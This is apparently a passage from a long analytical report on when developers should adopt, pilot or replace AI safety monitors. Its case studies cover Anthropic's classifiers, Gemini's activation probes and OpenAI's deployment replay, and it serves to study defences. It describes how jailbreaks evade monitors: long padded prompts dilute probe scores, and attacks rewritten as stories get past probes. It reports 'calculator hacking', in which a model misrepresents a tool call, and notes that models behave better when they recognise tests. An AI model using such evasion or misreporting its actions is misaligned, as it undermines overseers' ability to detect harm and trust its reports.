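An incident can change the best choice without changing anyone's opinion of the monitor. Suppose the company discovers that the harm is three times as common as it thought. The harm that a working monitor prevents rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, so the net benefit g rises from 0.4 to 1.4. With K still at 2.5, adopting now is worth 7.5 and piloting first is worth 6.7, because the loss from two months without a working monitor now outweighs the benefit of piloting. Adopting now becomes the better choice once g exceeds about 0.73 a month, a threshold the company could calculate before any incident.

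The case also assumes that the pilot is always right. If it were right only 80% of the time, the company would sometimes reject a good monitor and sometimes install a bad one. With the original benefit and a switching cost of 2.5, the pilot's value would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, which is no better than adopting at once.

### Waiting for someone else's evidence

A company that waits learns nothing in this case, so waiting is worth less than piloting. But another developer might test the same technique and publish the result. If the company with a switching cost of 2.5 knew that a published result would arrive in two months, waiting would be worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 for running its own pilot. If no result arrived, the company would have ten months left, and its best choice would be a late pilot worth 0.22. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of a result being published within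 two months is above about 71%.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied when system administrators should install security patches. Installing a patch early risks breaking the system if the patch is faulty, while installing it late risks a break-in. Administrators who wait can often learn of a patch's faults from others who have installed it, so the risk of unknowingly installing a bad patch falls over time. Meanwhile, the risk of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. Beattie and colleagues advise patching as soon as the expected cost of patching is no greater than the expected cost of a break-in. The expected cost of patching is the cost of installation plus the chance of a bad patch times the cost of recovering from it, and the expected cost of a break-in is its chance times the cost of recovery.

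To estimate the risk of a bad patch, Beattie and colleagues took 136 entries dated 1999 to 2001 from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and read the advisories for each to see whether the vendor had later replaced the patch. Twenty-four entries had no patch to assess. Of the other 112 patches, vendors had revised or withdrawn 20, or about 18%. The median time before a vendor announced a problem was 17.5 days, but one announcement took 500 days. When the researchers plotted how long vendors took to resolve all the issues, the curve bent at about 10 days and again at about 30. They suggest that administrators who can't estimate their local risk of a break-in patch at one of those two points. Shostack, one of the study's co-authors, summarises the finding in a later mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, as about one patch in six replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

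These dates rest on very little data, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the bends could be accidents of a small sample. They also had no usable figures for break-ins, so the 10 and 30 days reflect only the risk of a bad patch. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams work more theoretically, deriving patching strategies for large organisations from the trade-off between keeping data confidential and keeping systems available.

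The rule itself is also flawed, because Beattie and colleagues compare the total risk of a break-in with the total risk of a bad patch. An administrator choosing each day between patching today and patching tomorrow should instead compare how much one more day adds to the first risk and takes off the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18% of patches are bad and 4% of the remaining bad ones come to light each day. An unpatched machine has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, installation is free, and a break-in costs as much to repair as a bad patch. Waiting one day removes about 0.7 percentage points of bad-patch risk and adds a full point of break-in risk. The administrator should patch immediately, since each further day of waiting removes even less bad-patch risk and adds about as much break-in risk. Under the published rule, the administrator would wait until day 12, when the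 accumulated risk of a break-in overtakes the risk of a bad patch. A developer would make the same mistake by delaying a safeguard until the harm from waiting looks as large as the risk of adopting it.

Developers of AI systems also have fewer people to learn from. Thousands of administrators may install the same patch, but a company's new monitor often runs nowhere else. Even for administrators, waiting works only if others install the patch first. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their suggested delay would become much less effective if everyone adopted it.

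### What a pilot can leave behind

The pilot in the worked case gives only an answer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a preprint by the investor Tewari, models companies adopting AI for profit. It assumes instead that a pilot builds skills a company can use later, such as preparing its data and checking the system's output.

In the model, a company can deploy AI at the first of two dates. It then pays a sunk cost and earns money straight away, but its system benefits from only part of any later improvement in AI. It can instead wait until the second date, see how far AI has improved, and deploy only if that would be profitable. Or it can run a pilot, which costs a little and earns nothing at first but makes any later deployment more profitable.

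A pilot is better than waiting when it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs. A polished demonstration is therefore worth very little if the company learns nothing from it that it can reuse. If future AI progress becomes more uncertain but the expected amount stays the same, piloting and waiting both become more valuable, because a company that has not committed can decline to deploy if the improvement is disappointing. The expected value of deploying now does not change. Faster expected progress can make deploying now less attractive relative to piloting or waiting if the installed system would benefit little from that progress.

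In one of Tewari's examples, AI improves by 80% on average and a system deployed early captures a fifth of the improvement. Piloting is the best choice, with a value of 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. If the system captured four-fifths instead, deploying would be best, with a value of 0.358. The units are arbitrary and Tewari chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the sizes of these figures don't apply to real decisions.

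A safety team could still ask how much of its work would carry over to the next model. A probe's threshold and training may not, but a labelled collection of false flags and the tools for reviewing them probably would. In the worked case, a pilot that produced tools worth 0.3 to the next candidate would more than offset its cost of 0.2, even if the monitor failed. Full deployment may produce the same tools, and Tewari allows for learning there too, so the team should credit a pilot only with what it teaches beyond what full deployment would.

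An extension of Tewari's model subtracts a delay cost from the value of waiting and piloting, to represent customers lost to competitors. A developer of safeguards could use the same term to represent the harm that outsiders continue to suffer during the delay. In the example where the system captures a fifth of the improvement, a delay cost above 0.215 would make immediate deployment the best of the three options. The advice to commit late therefore depends on the delay cost being fairly low.

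Tewari also recommends deciding which observable results would lead from a pilot to deployment and which would end the pilot. Without these criteria, a pilot can become a recurring expense, and if it is testing a safety technique, it would also postpone protection indefinitely.

### When nobody knows the odds

Sometimes a company has no sensible basis for estimating p. It can then look at its maximum regret, which is the most that each choice could fall short of what turns out to have been the best one. With the original benefit and a switching cost of 2.5, the outcomes in millions of dollars are:

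| Choice | Outcome if the monitor works | Outcome if it fails | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Pilot first | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

If the monitor works, the best choice was to adopt now, and piloting first leaves the company 1.0 worse off. If the monitor fails, the best choice was to reject it, and piloting first leaves the company 0.2 worse off. The maximum regret from piloting is therefore 1.0, less than half the maximum regret from either alternative.

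After the incident raises the monthly net benefit to 1.4, the maximum regrets become 2.7 for adopting, 3.0 for piloting and 14.3 for rejecting, so the company should adopt at once. The earlier calculation led to the same choice but required a value for p.

The drawback is that the method treats a candidate that almost certainly works the same as one that almost certainly doesn't. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of working, the pilot would lose 0.125 on average and the company should reject it. At 95%, adopting now would be worth 2.05, compared with about 1.2 for the pilot. A team with even rough evidence about p should use that evidence, and keep maximum regret for candidates it knows almost nothing about.

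### Losses too rare to average

The worked case treats harm as a steady monthly cost. Suppose instead that all of it comes from a disaster that would cost $500 million, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month, and would be prevented by a working monitor. The average harm is still $500,000 a month, and at a switching cost of $2.5 million the company should still run the pilot. But the average is now a poor guide to what will happen to the company. The chance of a disaster over 12 months is about 1.2%, so about 99 of every 100 companies that rejected the monitor would save money and appear to have decided well.

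The answer also depends on the monthly chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure. The company should adopt the monitor at once if that chance is above 1 in 600, and reject it if the chance is below about 1 in 1,300. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 600, the company would need about 1,800 months without a disaster. The two-month pilot can't settle the matter either, because the chance of a disaster during it is only about 1 in 500. Staff would have to test the monitor on simulated disasters and judge how well these resembled a real one.

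One loss of $500 million also adds as much to an average as a thousand losses of $500,000. The company might absorb each of the smaller losses and compensate the people affected, but the large one could bankrupt it and leave the victims without compensation.

Minimising maximum regret does not solve this problem. A company that rejected the monitor could regret it by nearly $500 million, and so could one that was still running its pilot when the disaster happened. A company following this rule would therefore immediately adopt anything with the slightest chance of preventing the disaster, at any price up to about $250 million. Above that price, it could regret paying for a useless monitor more than going without a working one.

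Pindyck describes an economic model in which a catastrophe can strike at random and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. He notes that this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect, equivalent to a higher discount rate. The model specifies how the chance of catastrophe rises with pollution, but a developer deciding whether to adopt a monitor has no comparable formula for how the chance of disaster depends on its safeguards.

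A more practical approach is to set a limit on the chance of disaster and choose the best option that stays within it. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster over the two months it takes to find out whether the monitor works. An ordinary pilot has a 1 in 500 chance, which is too high. Adopting now reduces this to 1 in 1,250, because the monitor has a 60% chance of working.

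The company could also temporarily turn off the features that could lead to the disaster while it runs the pilot. In the worked case, the pilot is worth $400,000 more than adopting now, and turning off those features for two months would prevent another $1 million of expected harm. The restricted pilot is therefore better than adopting now if turning off the features costs less than $1.4 million.

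## Deciding whether to wait for a better version

A developer may decide that a safety technique is worth adopting and then learn that a better version is a few months away. If it adopts the current version, it will probably have to install the new one soon afterwards. If it waits, people go without the technique's protection until the better version is ready.

Suppose both versions work, and the developer will install the next one whatever it does now. It should adopt the current version as well if:

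**g × T > X**

Here g is the monthly benefit of the current version after running costs, and T is the number of months until the next version goes into service. X, the extra switching cost, is the cost of installing the current version minus whatever that work saves on installing the next one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor costs $1.5 million to install and brings a net benefit of $0.4 million a month. The developer could reuse some of its test data and software for the next version, saving $0.3 million, so adopting now adds $1.2 million to the total cost. If the next version is eight months away, adopting now brings $3.2 million in benefits for that $1.2 million. Waiting is better only if the next version is less than three months away.

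The condition does not include the quality of the next version because the developer gets that version either way. Its quality does matter if the developer can afford only one installation. If the monitor has to serve for 24 months and each version costs the same to install, the next version would need to be worth at least $0.6 million a month to make up for the eight months without protection.

### When the next version is late

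A team that expects the next version in two months should wait. If the release then slips by two months, the same calculation will favor waiting again. After four two-month waits, the team has given up $3.2 million of protection to save $1.2 million, even though each decision looked sensible at the time.

*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that revises its expectations as time passes without an advance. The firm buys the best technology available once its own has fallen far enough behind. It may also buy a technology it had passed over, because the improvement it was waiting for has not arrived. A safety team can likewise treat each missed release date as evidence that the next estimate is also too optimistic.

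A team with no idea when the next version will arrive can decide in advance how long to wait. In the example, it could wait three months and then adopt the current version. By then, the lost protection would equal the extra switching cost. At worst, the team would lose $2.4 million, twice what it would have lost by adopting at the start. A developer tempted to put its own budget ahead of outsiders' losses should set a shorter limit.

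*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes how long American steelmakers waited to switch to the basic oxygen furnace. Engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American steel capacity. One of the models Hoppe surveys suggests that the producers may have been right to wait until the furnace was advanced enough. But they had a working method in the meantime, unlike a developer with no safeguard at all.

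*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a firm facing a series of innovations whose dates and value it can't predict. Depending on the circumstances, the firm does best to buy every version, keep the one it has, skip a version, or buy an older version after a newer one appears. In the model, a firm that adopts today's version also learns to make better use of later ones. The condition above leaves out this benefit, which makes waiting look better than it should.

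### Anthropic's two versions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a set of rules about what is allowed (the "constitution") and trains the classifiers on example conversations generated from it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

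Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, covering only biological weapons at first. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and that it expected to refine them and wanted to "jumpstart that process".

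The classifiers improved while they were in use. CyberScoop reported that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company said false positives had halved since May, when the classifiers were first used with Opus 4, and had fallen tenfold since it first described the system. This implies a fivefold drop before the Opus 4 release.

Anthropic published the next version in January 2026, after running it on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December to 1 January. Its announcement calls this run "deployment", but *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes it as only a shadow deployment. Neither gives a date when the new version began blocking requests.

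The researchers compared that version with two intermediate designs and their own implementation of the 2025 design:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused or flagged | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
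| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| 2026 version: probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new version was a smaller advance than Anthropic's headline figures suggest. It cut computing about 29-fold relative to the 2025 design, which is still a very large reduction. The advertised 40-fold cut is relative to the single classifier, which used 50% more computing than the 2025 design. The new version also reduced refusals by about a third, from the 0.073% of production traffic that the 2025 design was refusing by the time of this comparison to 0.05%. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, measured from an earlier figure of 0.38%. The new version flagged slightly more traffic than either intermediate design.

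### Why two stages are cheaper

The 2026 version checks every exchange with an activation probe and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The average computing cost of an exchange is:

**cost = cost of screening + share passed on × cost of the larger classifier**

In the earlier two-stage design, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the larger classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the design averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Screening accounts for about 77% of that, so the obvious next step was a screening model that used less compute.

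*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses Google's Gemma models to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the average computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

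It is acceptable for the screen to flag many harmless exchanges because the larger classifier checks them before the system refuses anything. The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination stopped more attacks in tests than either did alone.

Some of the saving came from better models and software. The updated larger classifier alone cost a third as much as the single classifier it replaced. Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not exist when Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, so the company could not have had this version then.

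### How much harder the new version is to break

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for jailbreaks. It counted a vulnerability as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 per thousand queries for the 2025 design to 0.005 for the 2026 version.

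The second figure rests on a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three later designs combined, which had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This supports having one classifier read the prompt and answer together, as all three do, but it doesn't show which of the three designs is best.

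These calculations treat queries as independent attempts, but they aren't independent, because a tester may send thousands of variations on one idea. The conditions also changed between tests. The classifiers guarded different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards before testing the two-stage designs. Anthropic thinks which model was guarded matters little for comparing the first two designs.

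A bounty programme may also fail to attract the most capable attackers. No participant found a method that made the earlier two-stage design answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a field), although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### What waiting would have saved and risked

If Anthropic had waited for the 2026 version, it would have gone without the classifiers for at least seven months, from 22 May 2025 to the end of the shadow deployment. It would have avoided one installation and the computing cost of running the older design. At 23.7% overhead, seven months of that cost equals about seven weeks of the guarded models' ordinary computing bill. The true figure was probably lower, since Anthropic expected only "moderate" overhead at launch and later made changes to reduce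 it. Users would also have avoided refusals on 0.073% of requests, though some of those refusals were justified.

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, and it could not yet show that for Opus 4. Waiting would therefore have meant either breaking the policy by releasing Opus 4 without the classifiers or holding back its best model for seven months. The sales lost by holding it back would probably have cost far more than the computing.

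The harm that the classifiers prevented is much harder to estimate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against the classifiers since launch, whereas many such jailbreaks work on models without this protection. Private testers found some, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. The classifiers were also off for eleven months on the contractor platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, according to The Next Web. Nobody knows how many people would have tried to use Opus 4 to build a weapon, or whether it would have helped them much.

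We can still estimate how much risk the classifiers had to remove to justify their cost. If running the guarded models cost $20 million a month (an invented figure), the classifiers would have cost at most about $33 million over seven months. They would have been worth this if they removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $33 billion, and a serious pandemic would cost far more than that. Someone who put the chance at 1 in a million could reasonably conclude that they were not worth it.

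Waiting might also have delayed the better version, because researchers found the weaknesses it fixes by attacking the 2025 design. Since May 2025 the bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active testers a month, and Anthropic can train its classifiers on their attempts. Grenadier and Weiss describe this kind of learning. However, Anthropic had already run a bounty on Claude Sonnet 3.7 before launch, and a shadow deployment can measure false flags, so it could have learned a good deal without blocking anyone's requests. The strongest reason for adopting the 2025 version was the protection it gave at the time.

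Anthropic has since faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026. It spent months strengthening the safeguards until it considered them "robust enough for a general release", as its launch announcement put it, but it did not wait to fix the false flags. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

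A blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more of them through.

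### Making the next switch cheaper

Anthropic could update Fable 5's classifier within weeks because the classifier is separate from the model it guards. A developer who builds a safeguard from replaceable components can change one and keep the rest, which lowers X and makes it easier to justify adopting the current version. Hoppe surveys economic models that support this, in which firms that can switch technologies only a limited number of times wait for a bigger improvement than a simple cost-benefit comparison would require.

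Much of the 2025 work carried over. Anthropic found that its existing prompt classifiers could also judge prompts and answers together without special training. It trained the probe on the same kind of generated conversations as the larger classifiers, and about a quarter of the data was enough. A developer planning for a second switch should therefore keep the rules, training examples and test attacks in a form that does not depend on any one classifier.

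Even a cheap component can be expensive to test. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before any significant change to its classifiers, and it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The connections between components also need testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that software bugs alone had created effective jailbreaks during development, and switching components frequently makes such bugs more likely.

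Probes are the hardest component to move to a new model. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training sets these weights to detect combinations of activations that tend to accompany dangerous content in that particular model. A new model may have a different number of activations. Even if the number is the same, the activations will represent information differently, so the old weights would produce a score that means very little.

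Retraining the probes takes little compute, since engineers can train several at once while the model processes the examples. They still have to choose a new threshold and repeat the attacks each time. The larger classifier takes text as input, so the team can use it with a new model unchanged, although they should check that it works on the new model's style of writing.

That also gives the developer a fallback if a new model is ready before its probe. The developer could send every exchange to the larger classifier, which would take about 18 times as much computation as the two-stage system but about a third less than the 2025 design. The classifier would miss the attacks that only the probe catches, and the developer would need to test it on its own before relying on it.

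## Testing a candidate under production conditions

A developer can test a new safeguard in four ways before relying on it, each closer to real use than the last. The first test uses held-out data, which are labelled examples that the developer kept back while building the safeguard. The second, replay, runs the safeguard on past conversations. The third, shadow deployment, runs it on live traffic without letting it act. The fourth is limited live use, in which the safeguard acts on a small share of live traffic.

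| Test | What the developer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Miss and false-flag rates on the kinds of case collected | Performance on kinds that nobody collected |
| Replay | False flags on ordinary past requests, or how a retrained model answers them | What users would have done next |
| Shadow deployment | False flags, speed and running cost on today's traffic | How users and attackers react when the technique blocks them |
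| Limited live use | Complaints, repeated attempts and efforts at evasion | Harms too rare to occur in a small share of traffic |

Developers can measure a monitor's miss rate directly only on held-out data, where the harmful cases are already labelled. On real traffic, staff can read everything the monitor flags, but the harmful conversations it missed are mixed in with millions of harmless ones. The later tests on real traffic still matter because real use differs from any collection of examples, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

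Cheaper tests should come first, since a good result may make an expensive one unnecessary. In the earlier worked case, a company gave its monitor a 60% chance of working, and its best choice was a pilot worth $0.7 million. Suppose it could first spend a few days on a replay that 90% of working monitors pass and 30% of useless ones pass. A pass would raise the chance that the monitor works to about 82%, high enough to adopt it without a pilot. A failure would lower the chance to about 18%, and a pilot would still be just worth running. Running the replay first raises the company's expected value from $0.7 million to about $0.94 million, so it should pay up to $240,000 for the replay.

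### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind deliberately tested its activation probes on data unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with public computer code. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The ordinary requests in the test set also came from different Google products than those in the training set.

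A probe scores every token in a prompt and has to combine the scores into one. The simple probe described earlier averages them, so a 200-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt hardly changes the result. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it also missed the attack among so many harmless tokens.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens keeps a long prompt from diluting the attack, but a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain a few tokens that happen to score highly. As a compromise, the design the researchers selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

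| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe: attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe: highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe: highest ten-token run (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
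| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

A developer who tested the probes only on attacks would conclude that the one using the highest-scoring tokens was the best in the table. But that probe also flags 44% of long harmless prompts, so it could not be used in production.

Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. The selected design had nearly the same overall error after training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to cope with new conditions. The selected probe had both but still missed about 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included multi-turn conversations.

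The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either alone, but sending many more raised it again. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The saving is much more certain, since a combination with a lower measured error than Flash alone cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

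Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks in the table by turning each attack into a story that contained the same request. A second check confirmed that the rewritten version still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, about twice as many as Flash did. Each came from a single rewrite, whereas a real attacker could keep trying until something worked. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

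They also found a fault in their own testing. They had searched for better attacks with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program to raise its score. Some of the attacks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted the missing answer as a success. The team changed the scoring to count it as a failure. A developer testing a monitor should check for similar mistakes, since counting a crashed request as blocked makes the monitor look better than it is.

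Google deployed probes in the user-facing version of Gemini despite their weakness against rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful, but they give no miss or false-flag rates from live traffic in their main text. Google already had reason to worry about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set. This put the model past the company's early-warning threshold but below the level it considers critical, and Google DeepMind said it would keep deploying safeguards as a precaution. Given that risk, a probe that takes little compute and stops more than half of rewritten attacks is worth having if the alternative is to stop none, but it would be a poor reason to remove another safeguard.

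### How OpenAI replays past conversations

Replay is simple for a monitor, which can read stored conversations as they are, though an activation probe also needs the model to process the text again to recreate the activations it reads. A retrained model has to write new answers, because the stored ones came from its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) describes how the company does this.

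OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. Another language model then grades the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, while an automated audit looks for new kinds. OpenAI uses the share of bad answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then runs the same graders on real traffic after release to check the forecast. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

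The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares replay with OpenAI's standard test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. The two methods could be compared in 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the standard test in 7.

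Replay did less well against the simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay's average score was no better than that forecast's. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about changes of that size, but they can't tell beforehand which categories will be affected.

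OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues add that the team finalized the forecasts before looking at the production results, but used a method that had been updated after the model's release.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A team can measure the effect of such differences beforehand by replaying the model already in service and comparing its behaviour in the replay with its real behaviour.

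Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replay can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says in its overview that the method surfaced the behaviour before release. The paper claims only that an audit of simulated conversations "would have surfaced it". The team ran that audit in hindsight, on one fairly common fault it already knew about. OpenAI did use replay in advance for GPT-5.5, simulating its own staff's use of the model as a coding agent, and forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

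Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. A judge model then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The imitator fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the rate that guessing would produce.

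Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise, so it is less likely to behave better than usual during them. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples in every conventional test the researchers tried.

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a replay of 300,000 messages would have about a 22% chance of containing no example. The finding that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new misbehaviour applied only to behaviour with a rate of about 1 in 33,000 or higher. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

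Past traffic also reflects what people asked the old model. Williams and colleagues warn that a new feature could change these requests. They also left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. For a safety technique, the most important omission is attackers' response to it, because the stored conversations took place before the safeguard existed and so contain no attempts to get round it.

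### How many cases a test needs

A monitor that catches all of 300 test attacks could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks. If the monitor had missed one of the 300, the limit would be about 1.6%.

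This calculation assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the monitor will face, which is rarely true. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of rewritten ones, and testing more short attacks would not have revealed the second figure. The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 300 were variations on ten ideas, and the monitor always caught either every version of an idea or none, the developer would have only ten independent results, and the limit would be about 26%.

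False flags need much larger samples because they are so rare. Suppose a developer expects a false-flag rate f of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged, and wants to measure it to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. The number of harmless exchanges needed is:

**n = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (f × 0.1²) ≈ 770,000**

Those exchanges would produce about 384 false flags, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. Far fewer exchanges, about 31,000, would measure the rate to within half its value, which is enough to tell 0.05% from 0.5%.

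On a service with a million exchanges a day, a shadow deployment on all traffic would reach 770,000 exchanges in under a day, while a live trial on 1% of traffic would take 77 days. The developer should therefore measure false flags in the shadow deployment and use the live trial to find out how people respond.

False flags outnumber correct ones even more heavily when harm is rarer than in the earlier example. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In ten million exchanges, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its flags would be correct. Catching every harmful exchange would raise this to 2%, while halving the false-flag rate would raise it to 3.5%.

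A second check improves these figures much more. If a larger classifier reads the 5,090 flagged exchanges, clears 98% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, about 186 flags remain and 46% of them are correct. It would also clear four or five harmful exchanges that the first monitor had caught. Having only 1.8% of the first monitor's flags correct is acceptable if a flag just leads to further checking that costs a fraction of a cent, but not if it closes somebody's account.

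The ten harmful exchanges that the monitor missed are among nearly ten million it did not flag, so staff would have to read about a million of those at random to find one. A developer therefore has to estimate the miss rate with planted or simulated attacks, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

### What the candidate adds

To estimate the share of harm that a candidate would prevent, a developer needs to know which attacks it catches that the incumbent misses. Suppose the developer runs both monitors on the same 200 attacks, with these invented results:

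| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent catches** | 150 | 10 |
| **Incumbent misses** | 25 | 15 |

The incumbent catches 80% of the attacks and the candidate 87.5%. If the developer runs both, it catches 25 more attacks than with the incumbent alone. If it replaces the incumbent with the candidate, it gains those 25 but loses 10 that only the incumbent catches, for a net gain of 15. The developer should look closely at those 10 before switching, since they may all be of one dangerous kind.

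A much weaker monitor could be the better addition. If it caught only 60 of the 200 attacks, but 30 of those were among the 40 that the incumbent misses, it would add more than the candidate. Two monitors can fail very differently. In the Gemini results, the selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks built from publicly known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe did far worse on rewritten attacks. A developer should therefore favour adding a technique that works differently from the one it has.

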